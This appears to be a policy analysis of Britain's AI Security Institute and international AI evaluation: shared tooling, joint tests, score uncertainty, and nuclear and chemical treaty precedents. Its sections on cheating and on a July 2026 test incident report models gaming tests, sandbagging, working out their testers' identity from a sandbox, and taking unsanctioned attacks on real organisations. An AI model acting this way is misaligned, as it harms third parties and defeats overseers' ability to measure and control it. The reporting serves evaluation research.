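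The evidence on governments is thinner. The institute says that "other government institutions" have adopted Inspect, without naming them. South Korea's institute is one. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) describes a test in which it used a pipeline built on Inspect, while its partner, Singapore's institute, used an in-house pipeline. Singapore also has its own testing toolkit, Moonshot. The OECD's *Inspect* page lists the software in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, which helps people find it but doesn't commit any OECD member to using it.

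In mid-2026 the institute also published an "Engineering Playbook" on the computing systems behind its tests, so that other organisations could build "their own AISI". Sharing these methods probably does more for AI safety than keeping them in London would, but it also makes Britain's knowledge less scarce, which by Moravcsik's reasoning reduces Britain's influence. The institute also doesn't control everything built on Inspect. For example, a London non-profit now maintains Inspect Evals, according to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*.

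### The network and its members

Ten governments and their testing bodies work together in a network they founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they dropped "safety" from the name and made Britain the coordinator, and Narayan promised to "lead from the front", according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

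In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US standards agency NIST credits its own Center for AI Standards and Innovation with founding the network and doesn't mention Britain's role as coordinator. It says that the members' early consensus reflects many of the centre's efforts, and that the centre will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests".

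The network's first guidance gives some support to the American version. By February 2026 the members had agreed on eight general points, such as that testers should decide what a test is for before running it and should report how uncertain the results are. Britain, as coordinator, undertook to lead the drafting of fuller guidance from such points, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Britain coordinated the writing of the resulting guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which builds mainly on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, and often refers readers to it for detail. It mentions Moonshot alongside Inspect as a source of ready-made tests.

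The AI Security Institute reported that other members of the network have published papers too. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, France's about what to test when money is short, and Canada's about how much testers should disclose. The Canadian paper, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, also lists a contribution from the EU's AI Office. If the network ever drafted an annex, Britain would have several capable co-authors, and they might not want Britain to lead the drafting.

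The guidance is addressed to independent evaluators, and nobody has to follow it. Within weeks, the Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) summarised it for Australian evaluators, which is a modest sign of acceptance. But the members left out how to interpret results, and an agreement would have to cover that because someone has to decide what score indicates too much danger. In San Diego, the participants couldn't even agree on how flexible a template for test reports should be.

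The network's limited membership is a bigger obstacle for Britain. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up institutes since the network began, according to CEPA, but none is a member in its own right. Only eight of the G20's 21 members belong to the network, counting the EU. China, India and Brazil are not members, and they may be reluctant to accept methods from a group in which, according to NIST, the American delegates aim to "counter authoritarian influence".

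### Same test, different scores

The institutes have also run the same tests separately to see whether they would get the same results. Often they didn't.

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They chose easy public benchmarks because they wanted to compare methods, not learn about the model. On school maths problems their first results differed by more than five percentage points, although all three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Their staff exchanged code and logs, read the model's replies together and found that the results differed because the teams' software extracted final answers in different ways and the teams had set different limits on reply length. Singapore's score rose by more than six points after the correction, according to the International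 Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

The gap was wider on a reading test, where the American score was more than nine points above the British one. This gap came from the testers' instructions to the model rather than from faulty code. The Americans had spent extra time improving theirs and had asked the model to reason before answering, while the British and Singaporean testers gave it only basic instructions. Which score is right depends on whether the tester wants to know what the model can do at its best or what it does for an ordinary user.

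| Test | Singapore | Britain | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, 2024 (% correct) | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 | Did not take part |
| Reading, 2024 (F1, a score out of 100 that penalises wrong and missing material) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 | Did not take part |
| Workplace tasks, 2026 (% of one model's runs fully correct and safe) | 58.3 | Did not take part | Did not take part | 35.0 |

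Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise, which tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A third exercise, on AI agents, followed in July 2025. The United States does not appear among the participants in either exercise.

Singapore ran half of the third exercise on Moonshot, giving two models tasks in nine languages that involved fraud or the leaking of private information. People in the participating countries judged whether the models had behaved safely, and Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. The AI Security Institute reported that the better model passed at most about 57% of the tasks in any language, compared with about 99% for the best results in an earlier exercise on ordinary conversation, which used different models and tasks. Britain could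 not easily have done this work alone, because the work required fluent speakers of Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi who could also follow what a software agent was doing.

Britain led the other half, on hacking. The British, European and Australian teams ran two open-weight models on 119 exercises, and Britain suggested code to translate the models' output into Inspect's format. For one benchmark, they used a version written by the American centre, which wasn't taking part. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the small pieces models break text into), produced almost no extra successes. They also found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. This matters for a safety rule, because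 a missing file can make a model fail a hacking test and look less dangerous than it is.

The Singapore–Korea test of June 2026 is the most instructive on shared software. The two institutes wrote 12 workplace scenarios, such as onboarding a new employee without revealing a colleague's health records. Each institute ran every scenario ten times on each of three models. They used the same marking criteria and the same judge model, but each built its own test environment. On the six scenarios that Singapore wrote, one model was fully correct and safe in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore and 21 of 60 in Korea. Both institutes found it safe in nearly every run, so almost all of the difference came from how well it did the job. On the same scenarios, the two institutes' scores for each of the other two models were within four points of each other.

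If a rule had required success in half the runs, that model would have passed in Singapore and failed in Korea. Both institutes could have used Inspect and still disagreed, because Inspect lets each tester choose the instructions, the time limits and how the program imitates a human user. An agreement would need a protocol that fixes those choices. This is a good reason to have experienced testers write the annex, and the institute's staff are obvious candidates. But a government could also use these discrepancies as an excuse to reject a foreign result it dislikes. The institutes resolved the maths discrepancy because friendly teams met every week and could examine an open model. British and Chinese testers arguing over an unreleased American model would have neither advantage.

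### Agreements between pairs of institutes

The institute also works bilaterally with foreign counterparts. UK AISI lists a collaboration with Inria, France's national computing research institute, from February 2024, an agreement with the American institute from that April, and a partnership with Canada's, announced by May. Baroness Lloyd told Parliament of another with Singapore's. The terms of the American agreement were ambitious, covering joint tests, shared access to models and staff transfers. The two institutes did test models from Anthropic and OpenAI together later that year.

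In May 2026 Narayan signed a memorandum in Canberra with Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister for technology. According to ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026), the two countries' institutes will track what frontier models can do, including in cyberattacks, and share what they learn. The memorandum also allows for staff exchanges. The institutes will work together on international best practice for testing, which is the part most relevant to drafting an agreement.

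The staff exchanges may matter more than the agreements' wording. An Australian official who has spent six months in London will probably use British definitions later, much as Haas expected of experts who move into ministries. But ministers have presented the agreements as commitments to do research and share information, not as promises to support a British text. Apart from the United States, the partners are mostly governments that Britain would have had little trouble talking to anyway.

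### The International AI Safety Report

The institute has come nearest to multilateral drafting through the International AI Safety Report, a scientific report that grew out of the Bletchley summit. The second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) came out in February 2026. Bengio chairs the report and leads more than 30 writers, mostly from universities and research organisations, and none of those listed works for the institute. The institute shares the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec research centre where Bengio works, and the new edition lists nine secretariat staff from the institute and five from Mila. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) describes the institute's job as "operational support".

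Governments comment on the drafts through a panel of experts they nominate, but they can't remove a sentence they object to. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedure for the first edition. The secretariat collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. If members disagree, the chair and the secretariat look for wording that everyone can accept, and if they find none, the chair decides. A member who still objects can ask for a footnote or a note in an appendix. The procedure for the second edition was similar, and the writers used the panel's comments "where appropriate".

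The panel for the second edition had nominees from 29 countries, including China and India, and from the EU, the OECD and the UN, but not from the United States. The United States had a nominee as late as July 2025, a Commerce Department lawyer listed in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, but it declined to back the new edition. This is awkward for Britain because Burnham's compact needs both the United States and China, and China is not in the network that includes the United States.

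Backing the report doesn't commit a government to much, either. The panel gave only technical feedback, and Bengio and colleagues state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. A government that distrusts a report with a secretariat in a British ministry can also cite a UN report instead. A UN scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It covers a wider range of subjects, including culture, education and human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

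Summarising evidence is also much easier to agree on than writing obligations. Bengio and colleagues found that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. An Indian or Chinese nominee can accept that sentence at no cost to anyone back home. Suppose a negotiator turned it into a duty:

> Each Party shall ensure that testers examine frontier models under conditions that the models cannot distinguish from ordinary use.

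Every government would now want to know who pays for such tests, whether its companies would have to hand over records of real conversations, and what happens if nobody can meet the standard. Its lawyers would probably review the sentence before its scientists did. A G20 chair would also have less power than Bengio, who can overrule a panel member and add a footnote, because a chair who did that to China would not get an agreement.

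Some arrangements fall in between. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested letting an advisory council amend the wording of the panel's annual report by a two-thirds vote. This was meant to encourage political buy-in, but it would give the experts less control over the text. The institute has no experience with such an arrangement, because the experts kept control of the report it supported. Bengio left the next step to others, saying in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that "the ball is in policymakers' hands".

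The secretariat work is still of some use to a British negotiator. The secretariat's staff have handled comments from dozens of nominees and have presumably learned which words upset which governments, which they could not have learned from the test results.

### Using British software and accepting a British draft

Habit is a reasonable argument for the view that expertise earns the drafting role. If testers in many countries already write their tests in Inspect, an annex in the same terms would be easy for them to adopt, while a rival method would mean rewriting tests and retraining staff. This difference in effort could well decide some technical questions, such as the format in which governments exchange logs.

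Foreign use of Inspect is a poor guide to whether states will accept the rest of an agreement. A foreign tester who downloads Inspect has accepted a software licence, and usually has no authority over foreign policy. The tester's government can oppose the Manchester Compact and still use Inspect, or change the code to suit itself, and Britain can't withdraw it. Making a tool that other countries use doesn't give Britain a special claim to write AI treaties. South Korea, for example, used Inspect in a project with Singapore that didn't involve Britain.

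A government would show consent only by doing something it could easily have refused to do, such as relying on a British test result for its own decision without repeating the test. The network's members did a little of this in the hacking exercise, when they divided up the runs and the analysis, but no company's product depended on the outcome.

A mandate from the network would count for more. Its members could ask Britain to draft a testing annex for governments, which would go well beyond coordinating advice for evaluators. But most of the network's representatives come from technical agencies, so the request would carry little political weight until their ministers endorsed it. Even then, China, India and Brazil would have had no say in it.

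A citation in an agreed text would spread acceptance more widely. If a G20 declaration named the network's guidance as the basis for national testing, every government that adopted the declaration would have accepted the method, including those outside the network. But they would have accepted only the method, and any country could have drafted the declaration.

The best evidence that other states accept Britain's lead in drafting an agreement would be line-by-line amendments to a British draft. Delegations that don't accept the draft as the basis for talks will circulate their own instead. The standards that the institute is preparing for the G20 should give delegations an early chance to do either.

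## Whether test results are firm enough to support obligations

If other delegations start amending a British draft on testing, they will soon reach the clause that forbids countries to allow the release of a model above some danger threshold. Adopting that clause will give test scores legal consequences. A company could lose a product over a score, and one government could accuse another of breaking the agreement. So far the institute's scores have gone mostly to developers who wanted help and could ignore a result that looked a few points off.

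### What a treaty needs from a measurement

For a test to support obligations, different parties need to get the same result from it. The institutes' joint exercises have already included a model that could have passed in Singapore and failed in South Korea, and in a dispute each government would believe the result that suited it.

The score also has to predict real harm. Regulators can compare a car's crash-test rating with injuries on the roads because there are plenty of crashes. AI testers have very little data on real harm. The Straits Times reported that Burnham told a parliamentary committee there were more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. That is consistent with the institute's finding that models are getting better at hacking. But to check a test against those attacks, someone would have to know which models the attackers used and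 what those models had scored.

A treaty test must be hard to game, whether by a developer training a model on the questions or by a model cheating. It must also stay valid as models change. A hacking test from early 2026 may already be too easy, whereas a radiation detector from 1990 still detects radiation.

Keeping the AI Security Institute's tests secret prevents developers from preparing for them, but it also prevents foreign governments from repeating them. Several countries could avoid this problem by jointly writing a large pool of secret tasks and drawing a new set for each model. A model's result would then depend partly on chance, because some sets would suit it better than others.

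### Fifty out of a hundred

Suppose the annex sets the limit at 45%, so that no country may release a model that can solve more than 45% of the tasks in the pool. Testers draw 100 tasks and the model solves 50. It looks like a clear failure, but with another 100 tasks it might have solved 44 or 57. Statisticians estimate this margin of error with a simple formula:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

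Here p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. The 1.96 gives a 95% interval, meaning about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the model's true success rate. If a model solves 50 out of 100 tasks, the margin is 9.8 points, so the interval runs from about 40% to 60%. The legal limit is well inside that interval. A model with a true rate of exactly 45% would solve 50 or more of the 100 tasks nearly one time in five.

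More tasks would help:

| Tasks | Solved | 95% interval | Is the 45% limit outside it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 35 | 38% to 62% | No |
| 100 | 50 | 40% to 60% | No |
| 400 | 200 | 45.1% to 54.9% | Only just |
| 1,000 | 500 | 46.9% to 53.1% | Yes |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks, and experts have to write and check each one. If the model had solved 46% instead of 50%, the testers would need about 9,500 tasks to be confident that it was over the limit. The institute's full suite of short cyber tasks has 96. Running the same 100 tasks ten times shows how consistent the model is on those tasks, but very little about how it would do on others. The formula also understates the margin, because it assumes that the tasks are a random sample, and nobody has a list of all possible cyberattacks to sample from.

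Drafters would have to decide whether to allow a model whose confidence interval includes the 45% limit. If the rule blocks a model only when its whole interval is above 45%, a model can score 54 out of 100 and still be sold. If the rule allows a model only when its whole interval is below 45%, the model has to score 35 or less. The model that scored 50 is legal under the first rule and illegal under the second. With 1,000 tasks, the two rules would give different results only for scores between roughly 42% and 48%.

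English drink-driving law had the same problem. For decades the limit was 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath, but the police generally didn't prosecute below 40. Statisticians can say how large such an allowance should be, but governments have to decide whether it favours the company or the public.

### The same model with a better setup

The testers' setup is the other main source of error, and even 10,000 tasks wouldn't fix it. An AI agent's score on a hacking task depends on its tools, its instructions and how many tokens it may use. Suppose the testers in the example raise the token limit and the same model now solves 62 tasks instead of 50. Under the rule that favours the developer, the model has gone from legal to illegal.

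Real effects can be larger than this. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measured the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which models succeed half the time. GPT-5.3 Codex's result rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the testers reran its failed tasks with a limit of 10 million tokens. The AI Security Institute has also found that raising such limits changes how fast frontier models as a whole appear to improve. The effect varies by model, though, and doubling the limit barely helped the two open-weight models in the institutes' joint hacking exercise.

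An annex could fix the token limit, which would at least treat all developers alike. But a criminal gang can spend whatever it likes.

Better test setups usually raise scores, so a score is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what the model can do. While a high score shows that the model has the ability, a low score may only show that these testers didn't bring it out with the budget they had. This is a problem for the imagined clause, which would use low scores as grounds for allowing a release.

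### A hardened network and a moving gap

The institute's most striking recent result is a high score, published on 1 December 2026 in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network for a model to break into, and the hardest the institute has built. Designers planted weaknesses in earlier ranges for models to find, but planted none in this one. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

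| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

By the same 95% standard, 12 successes in 12 runs put the true success rate on this network at about 74% or higher. That is well above a limit of 45%, so 12 runs are enough to show that the model exceeds it, even though the earlier example needed 400 tasks. The result's scope is a greater concern for a negotiator. All the runs were on a single network, so they can't show what share of well-defended companies the model could break into. The institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result is about the model's ability and not about the product that OpenAI sells.

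The result also supports OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI had given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating when it launched the model in November. The company and the government's testers therefore agreed on the measurement, but their agreement didn't settle whether the model should go on sale.

Zero Energy also shows how quickly tests go out of date. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, and the Astra models beat it the first time the institute tested them. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", Henry de Zoete wrote, according to Constantin. Once every new model passes a test, passing can't be used to rank them, although time and cost still can. GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy for about 40% of what its predecessor cost. If a treaty had named Zero Energy as its official test, the parties would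 already need to amend the treaty to replace it, which governments rarely do within five months.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is less dramatic and probably more useful to a drafter. It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those requiring an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The second was a group of cyber ranges, including a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which each model attacked ten times. The institute thinks this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

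On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that hadn't been at the frontier even when it was new. The institute's summary of "4 to 7 months" therefore fits GLM-5.2 but understates how far V4-Pro lags.

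If an agreement covered any open-weight model "within six months of the frontier", GLM-5.2 would be covered according to the short tasks but exempt according to The Last Ones. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found the model's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier. That would put GLM-5.2 almost exactly at the six-month limit. The results differ because the tests measure different things, not because any of them is wrong, so negotiators would have to choose which measure the treaty uses.

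The institute acknowledged weaknesses in its tests. It treated the range results as weaker evidence because it had few ranges, and those ranges lacked the active defenders a real company might have. It also hadn't tried especially hard to get the best out of the open models, so it had probably underestimated them slightly. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, so each one accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the score at that level.

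When the institute raised the limit to 50 million tokens per task and used its full suite, each open model still matched the same closed ones. Comparisons between models may therefore be more reliable than the scores themselves. A rule that a new model must not outperform a named older one could hold up better under a change of test setup than a rule that sets a percentage score.

Even a comparison between models needs a common budget, though. The study gave every model the same number of tokens, but at advertised prices a full-length range run cost about $85 with the closed model Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The gap between the two models might be much smaller if each had the same amount of money to spend.

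### Models that cheat

Gaming is harder to deal with than a short token limit because the model itself may be doing it. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that every model in its analysis sometimes tried to cheat on cyber tests, looking for ways to get credit without doing the task as intended. More capable models didn't clearly cheat more or less often. The institute thinks a developer's training methods have a large effect on cheating, so two equally skilled models could get different scores if one cheats more and the testers miss it.

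A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025 the institute compared ten methods of detecting this. To sandbag, a model would first have to detect that it was being tested, and there is some evidence that agents can. In April 2026 the institute put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, and despite precautions it worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of the people running it.

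These problems are worst for tests of how a model will behave, rather than what it can do. The AI Security Institute has described such tests as "still nascent" and the scientific problem as significantly harder. Testers can show that a model is able to hack by watching it succeed once, but to test its behaviour they have to show what it would do when nobody is watching.

### The July 2026 test

An accident in the institute's own testing then gave it unusually direct evidence about behaviour. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a testing system, and they stopped the tests within about an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models had made 122 attempts on two simulated networks, and in 10 of them agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took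 two. Mythos 5's actions included the attempt to get malicious code into a real software project, but a human maintainer refused the code. The institute admitted that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow and had depended on people being alert.

The institute made several mistakes. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough. Nobody was monitoring the agents live, and the behaviour went unnoticed for three days. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. These errors don't fully explain the behaviour, since it sometimes occurred with correct instructions.

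Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The usual calculation gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%, but it assumes that the runs were independent. They weren't, because later agents found and used things that an earlier one had left online. If a treaty ban depended on this figure, the developer could reasonably argue that the faulty instructions and the overlap between runs made it useless. The incident is important because it shows that the behaviour is possible, but it can't give a rate reliable enough to put in a treaty annex.

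Outside experts disagreed about how badly the institute had done. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, compared the incident with similar ones at AI companies and said, "You just don't test without monitoring." The software developer Simon Willison was most surprised that the institute had run the agents without any network sandboxing. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" and approved of the disclosure, but agreed that monitoring should have been running from the start.

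The critics are right about the monitoring, and the institute accepted the point. It published its account a week after discovering the problem and planned an independent review by METR. It now requires testers to justify giving a model internet access, and it said it was introducing live monitoring. Anthropic said the case showed the need for a broader conversation about how to test increasingly capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It didn't attack the institute over the incident.

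In their October analyses, the institute and Anthropic tried to explain why the model acted as it did. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation for the institute's paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less prominently. The researchers therefore advised testers to take bad behaviour in a simulation seriously even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

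Anthropic also found severe overreach and dishonesty in its own model, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). The two organisations agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. The improvement could come from better training, or the newer models could be more aware of being tested.

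This disagreement is a serious problem for anyone drafting an obligation. If training explains the improvement, a model that passes the test is probably safer, but if awareness explains it, the pass is weak evidence of how the model will act elsewhere. Two expert teams with unusually good access to the evidence couldn't agree which explanation was right. Not all newer models have improved, either. In September the AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

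The incident probably damaged the institute's credibility as a place to send models more than its credibility as an author of test methods. A government asked to let its leading company's unreleased model go to London will first ask about security. But few organisations know as much about how such a test can go wrong, and an annex would need rules on internet access and live monitoring that draw on that kind of experience.

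### What the directors told the prime minister

De Zoete and Burnikell wrote their four-page letter to Burnham on 29 November 2026 because they were worried that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. According to The Straits Times, they wrote that the prospect of "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months". They stressed that their forecast that AI could outrun human control was highly uncertain. They were firmer that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and wrote that they knew of no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The AI Security Institute had published a report in May on how oversight of AI systems could degrade as models improve.

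The forecast gives negotiators a reason to act, but the forecasters are highly uncertain and say only that something "could" happen. A delegation can't use that to decide whether to set a limit at 45% or 60%.

The statement about safety techniques affects drafting more directly. A cautious government might propose that nobody may release a substantially more capable model without reliable evidence that its safety measures are adequate. If the directors are right, no developer could meet that requirement today, so the clause would work as a ban even though it sounds like a modest demand for evidence. Britain hasn't proposed a ban. It would have to either weaken the standard of evidence or admit how strict the rule was, and the institute's scientists couldn't make that choice for ministers.

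### Candour and the need for a rule

Some people will think better of the institute for disclosing its own mistakes and the limits of its tests. This openness makes its reports of other people's mistakes easier to believe, and it gives foreign delegations less reason to suspect that Britain is hiding something.

This argument works better for some admissions than for others. When the institute says that its monitoring failed or that a new test lasted one round, it embarrasses itself, so a sceptic has good reason to believe it. The warnings in the letter, however, help Burnham argue for the international agreement he wants. The directors may be entirely right, but a suspicious government won't treat the letter as an admission against interest.

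The opposing view is that the institute's candour about its tests' limits doesn't help a negotiator who has to write a rule on a deadline. A delegation that dislikes the testing clause can quote the institute's own statements that scores depend on the budget, models cheat, and the ranges lack active defenders. The Royal Statistical Society made a related complaint in an August 2026 letter to the AI minister, arguing that Britain's regulatory framework had developed faster than the methods and skills needed to evaluate AI systems. An international agreement could easily repeat that mistake on a larger scale.

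This second view is right about some rules and wrong about others, because different duties need different things from a test:

| Duty on governments or developers | What the test has to establish | Can present tests do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Give testers access and report the results | Nothing in particular | Yes |
| Restrict a model that scores far above a limit | That the model has a dangerous ability | Often, at least for hacking |
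| Allow a model that scores below a limit | That the model lacks the ability | Only weakly, since a better setup may raise the score |
| Allow a model because it behaved well | That it will behave well outside the test | No |

Negotiators could therefore require testing and reporting now, and add restrictions that apply when a result is as lopsided as 12 out of 12. They could also give every named test an expiry date, so that an outdated one lapses unless the parties renew it. The institute could still be open about its doubts, which are part of the reason for the expiry dates.

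Drafters can't yet confidently write a rule that lets a developer prove its model safe. The test evidence is weakest for loss of human control, the danger the directors wrote to Burnham about, because a good result may only mean that the model detected that it was being tested.

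## What earlier negotiations show about experts and drafting

Diplomats have built treaties on uncertain measurements before. For decades, opponents of a ban on nuclear tests argued that nobody could reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so a country could cheat undetected. Seismologists worked on the problem for 20 years, and governments eventually wrote a monitoring network into a treaty. Negotiators on chemical weapons, the ozone layer, bank capital and AI also relied on specialists. In all five negotiations, it is clear where the experts' work ended up and who drafted the text, but less clear why.

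### The nuclear test ban

In March 1976 Sweden gave the disarmament conference in Geneva working papers on monitoring a nuclear test ban. On 22 July the conference set up a Group of Scientific Experts, according to Console's *The GSE Story*. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019) says Sweden proposed the group, made up mostly of seismologists, to make at least some progress during the Cold War. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations, says states without nuclear weapons insisted on the group partly to answer the claim that nobody could verify a ban on underground tests. Governments restricted the group's work to seismic methods for political reasons, according to *Process Toward a World Free of Nuclear Weapons*.

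An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake occurs when rock slips along a fault, so the two produce different mixes of seismic waves. A distant station can detect the difference if the signal is strong enough. A network needs more stations and a quick way to combine their records to detect smaller explosions. The experts ran three large trials of such a network, and the third began full operation on 1 January 1995, a year into the treaty negotiations. Ringdal (1996) gives the group much of the credit for making seismic monitoring the best developed of the four methods planned for the treaty. The other three detect radioactive material, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air.

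British seismologists were prominent in this work. Console lists H. I. S. Thirlaway as a participant in earlier expert studies. Peter Marshall, from the monitoring branch of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, belonged to the group from the start and became the main coordinator of the negotiations on the monitoring system. Under his direction, experts prepared six options for the network. Four were designed to detect an explosion of one kiloton (equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT), and the others were for explosions of five kilotons and 100 tonnes.

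Some delegates worried that a network designed for one kiloton would give the nuclear powers permission to test below it. Marshall explained that the figure was a guide for designing an affordable system and did not affect what the treaty banned. The scientists expected the network to detect much smaller explosions in practice, and a government planning one couldn't be sure of escaping detection. UNIDIR credits Marshall with explaining the options so that delegations with few scientists could choose confidently. He also pointed out the political consequences of each option, which seems to have calmed the arguments. The AI institute's staff could reasonably hope to play the same role in talks on AI testing.

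Even so, governments argued over the monitoring system. China wanted to add satellites. The United States wanted the international data centre to list the events it detected and leave governments to interpret them. Developing countries had few analysts and wanted the centre to do some of the interpretation. Countries without AI testers might well ask for similar help.

Marshall influenced only part of the treaty. By the end of 1995 the delegations had a 97-page draft with more than 1,200 pairs of square brackets. Iran presented a complete alternative on 22 February 1996, and Australia presented another a week later. Many delegates found both useful, but China, India and Pakistan insisted that neither should pre-empt the official draft. The committee's chair, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, issued an outline in March and a clean text on 28 May. Delegations worked from his text from then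 on, although they never formally decided to.

Ramaker used Australia's wording for the central ban, the treaty's most important sentence, even though Australia was not leading the drafting. Australia might have both led the drafting and chaired the talks, but France blocked its ambassador, who had wide support, for reasons that had little to do with technical ability.

The nuclear powers opposed changes to the chair's text once they found it acceptable. President Bill Clinton announced on 26 July that the United States would support it "without change", and an American official repeated this to the Conference on Disarmament a few days later. The other four recognised nuclear powers also came to support the text and discouraged amendments, according to ScienceBlog (1996), which carried a UN press release. The conference worked by consensus, so it could not approve the treaty when India refused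 to agree. Australia asked the UN General Assembly (1996) to consider the treaty instead. The Assembly, which could decide by vote, adopted it by 158 votes to three.

British diplomats were less helpful than British scientists. They pressed for a rule that would keep the treaty from taking effect until India, Israel and Pakistan joined. Ramaker's first draft tied entry into force to ratification by the 37 states that would host the main seismic stations or radionuclide laboratories, an idea that came from either Britain or Canada. Scientists who had designed the network warned against making the network a political hostage. The final text used a different list of 44 states, including India. According to UNIDIR, one senior European diplomat called the article "Britain's Revenge". The treaty has still not entered into force.

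So other delegations accepted Marshall's leadership on monitoring even though they regarded his government as hostile to a complete ban. This suggests that delegations could trust the institute's scientists even if they distrusted British ministers. But that trust might not help Britain lead the drafting, since trust in Marshall did not extend to his government.

### Chemical weapons

Australia had more success with a complete draft in the talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Like Britain in AI today, it had good scientists and active diplomats but little power to make others agree.

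The negotiations had become stuck partly because many chemicals have both military and civilian uses. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. Negotiators needed rules that would catch a weapons programme without badly damaging the chemical industry. According to Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*, Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, tried to break the impasse in 1989 by chairing a conference of 66 countries and the world's leading chemical companies. He then assembled a small team in Geneva. One member, the chemist Robert Mathews, drafted the scientific, technical and verification parts of a text.

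Evans tabled the full draft in March 1992. Australia said it was not an alternative to the official negotiating text and, in the subtitle of its *Convention on the prohibition of the development, production, stockpiling and use*, called it a "model compromise text". This modesty was sensible because delegations that had spent years on the official text could borrow solutions from the Australian one without admitting that they had abandoned their own work.

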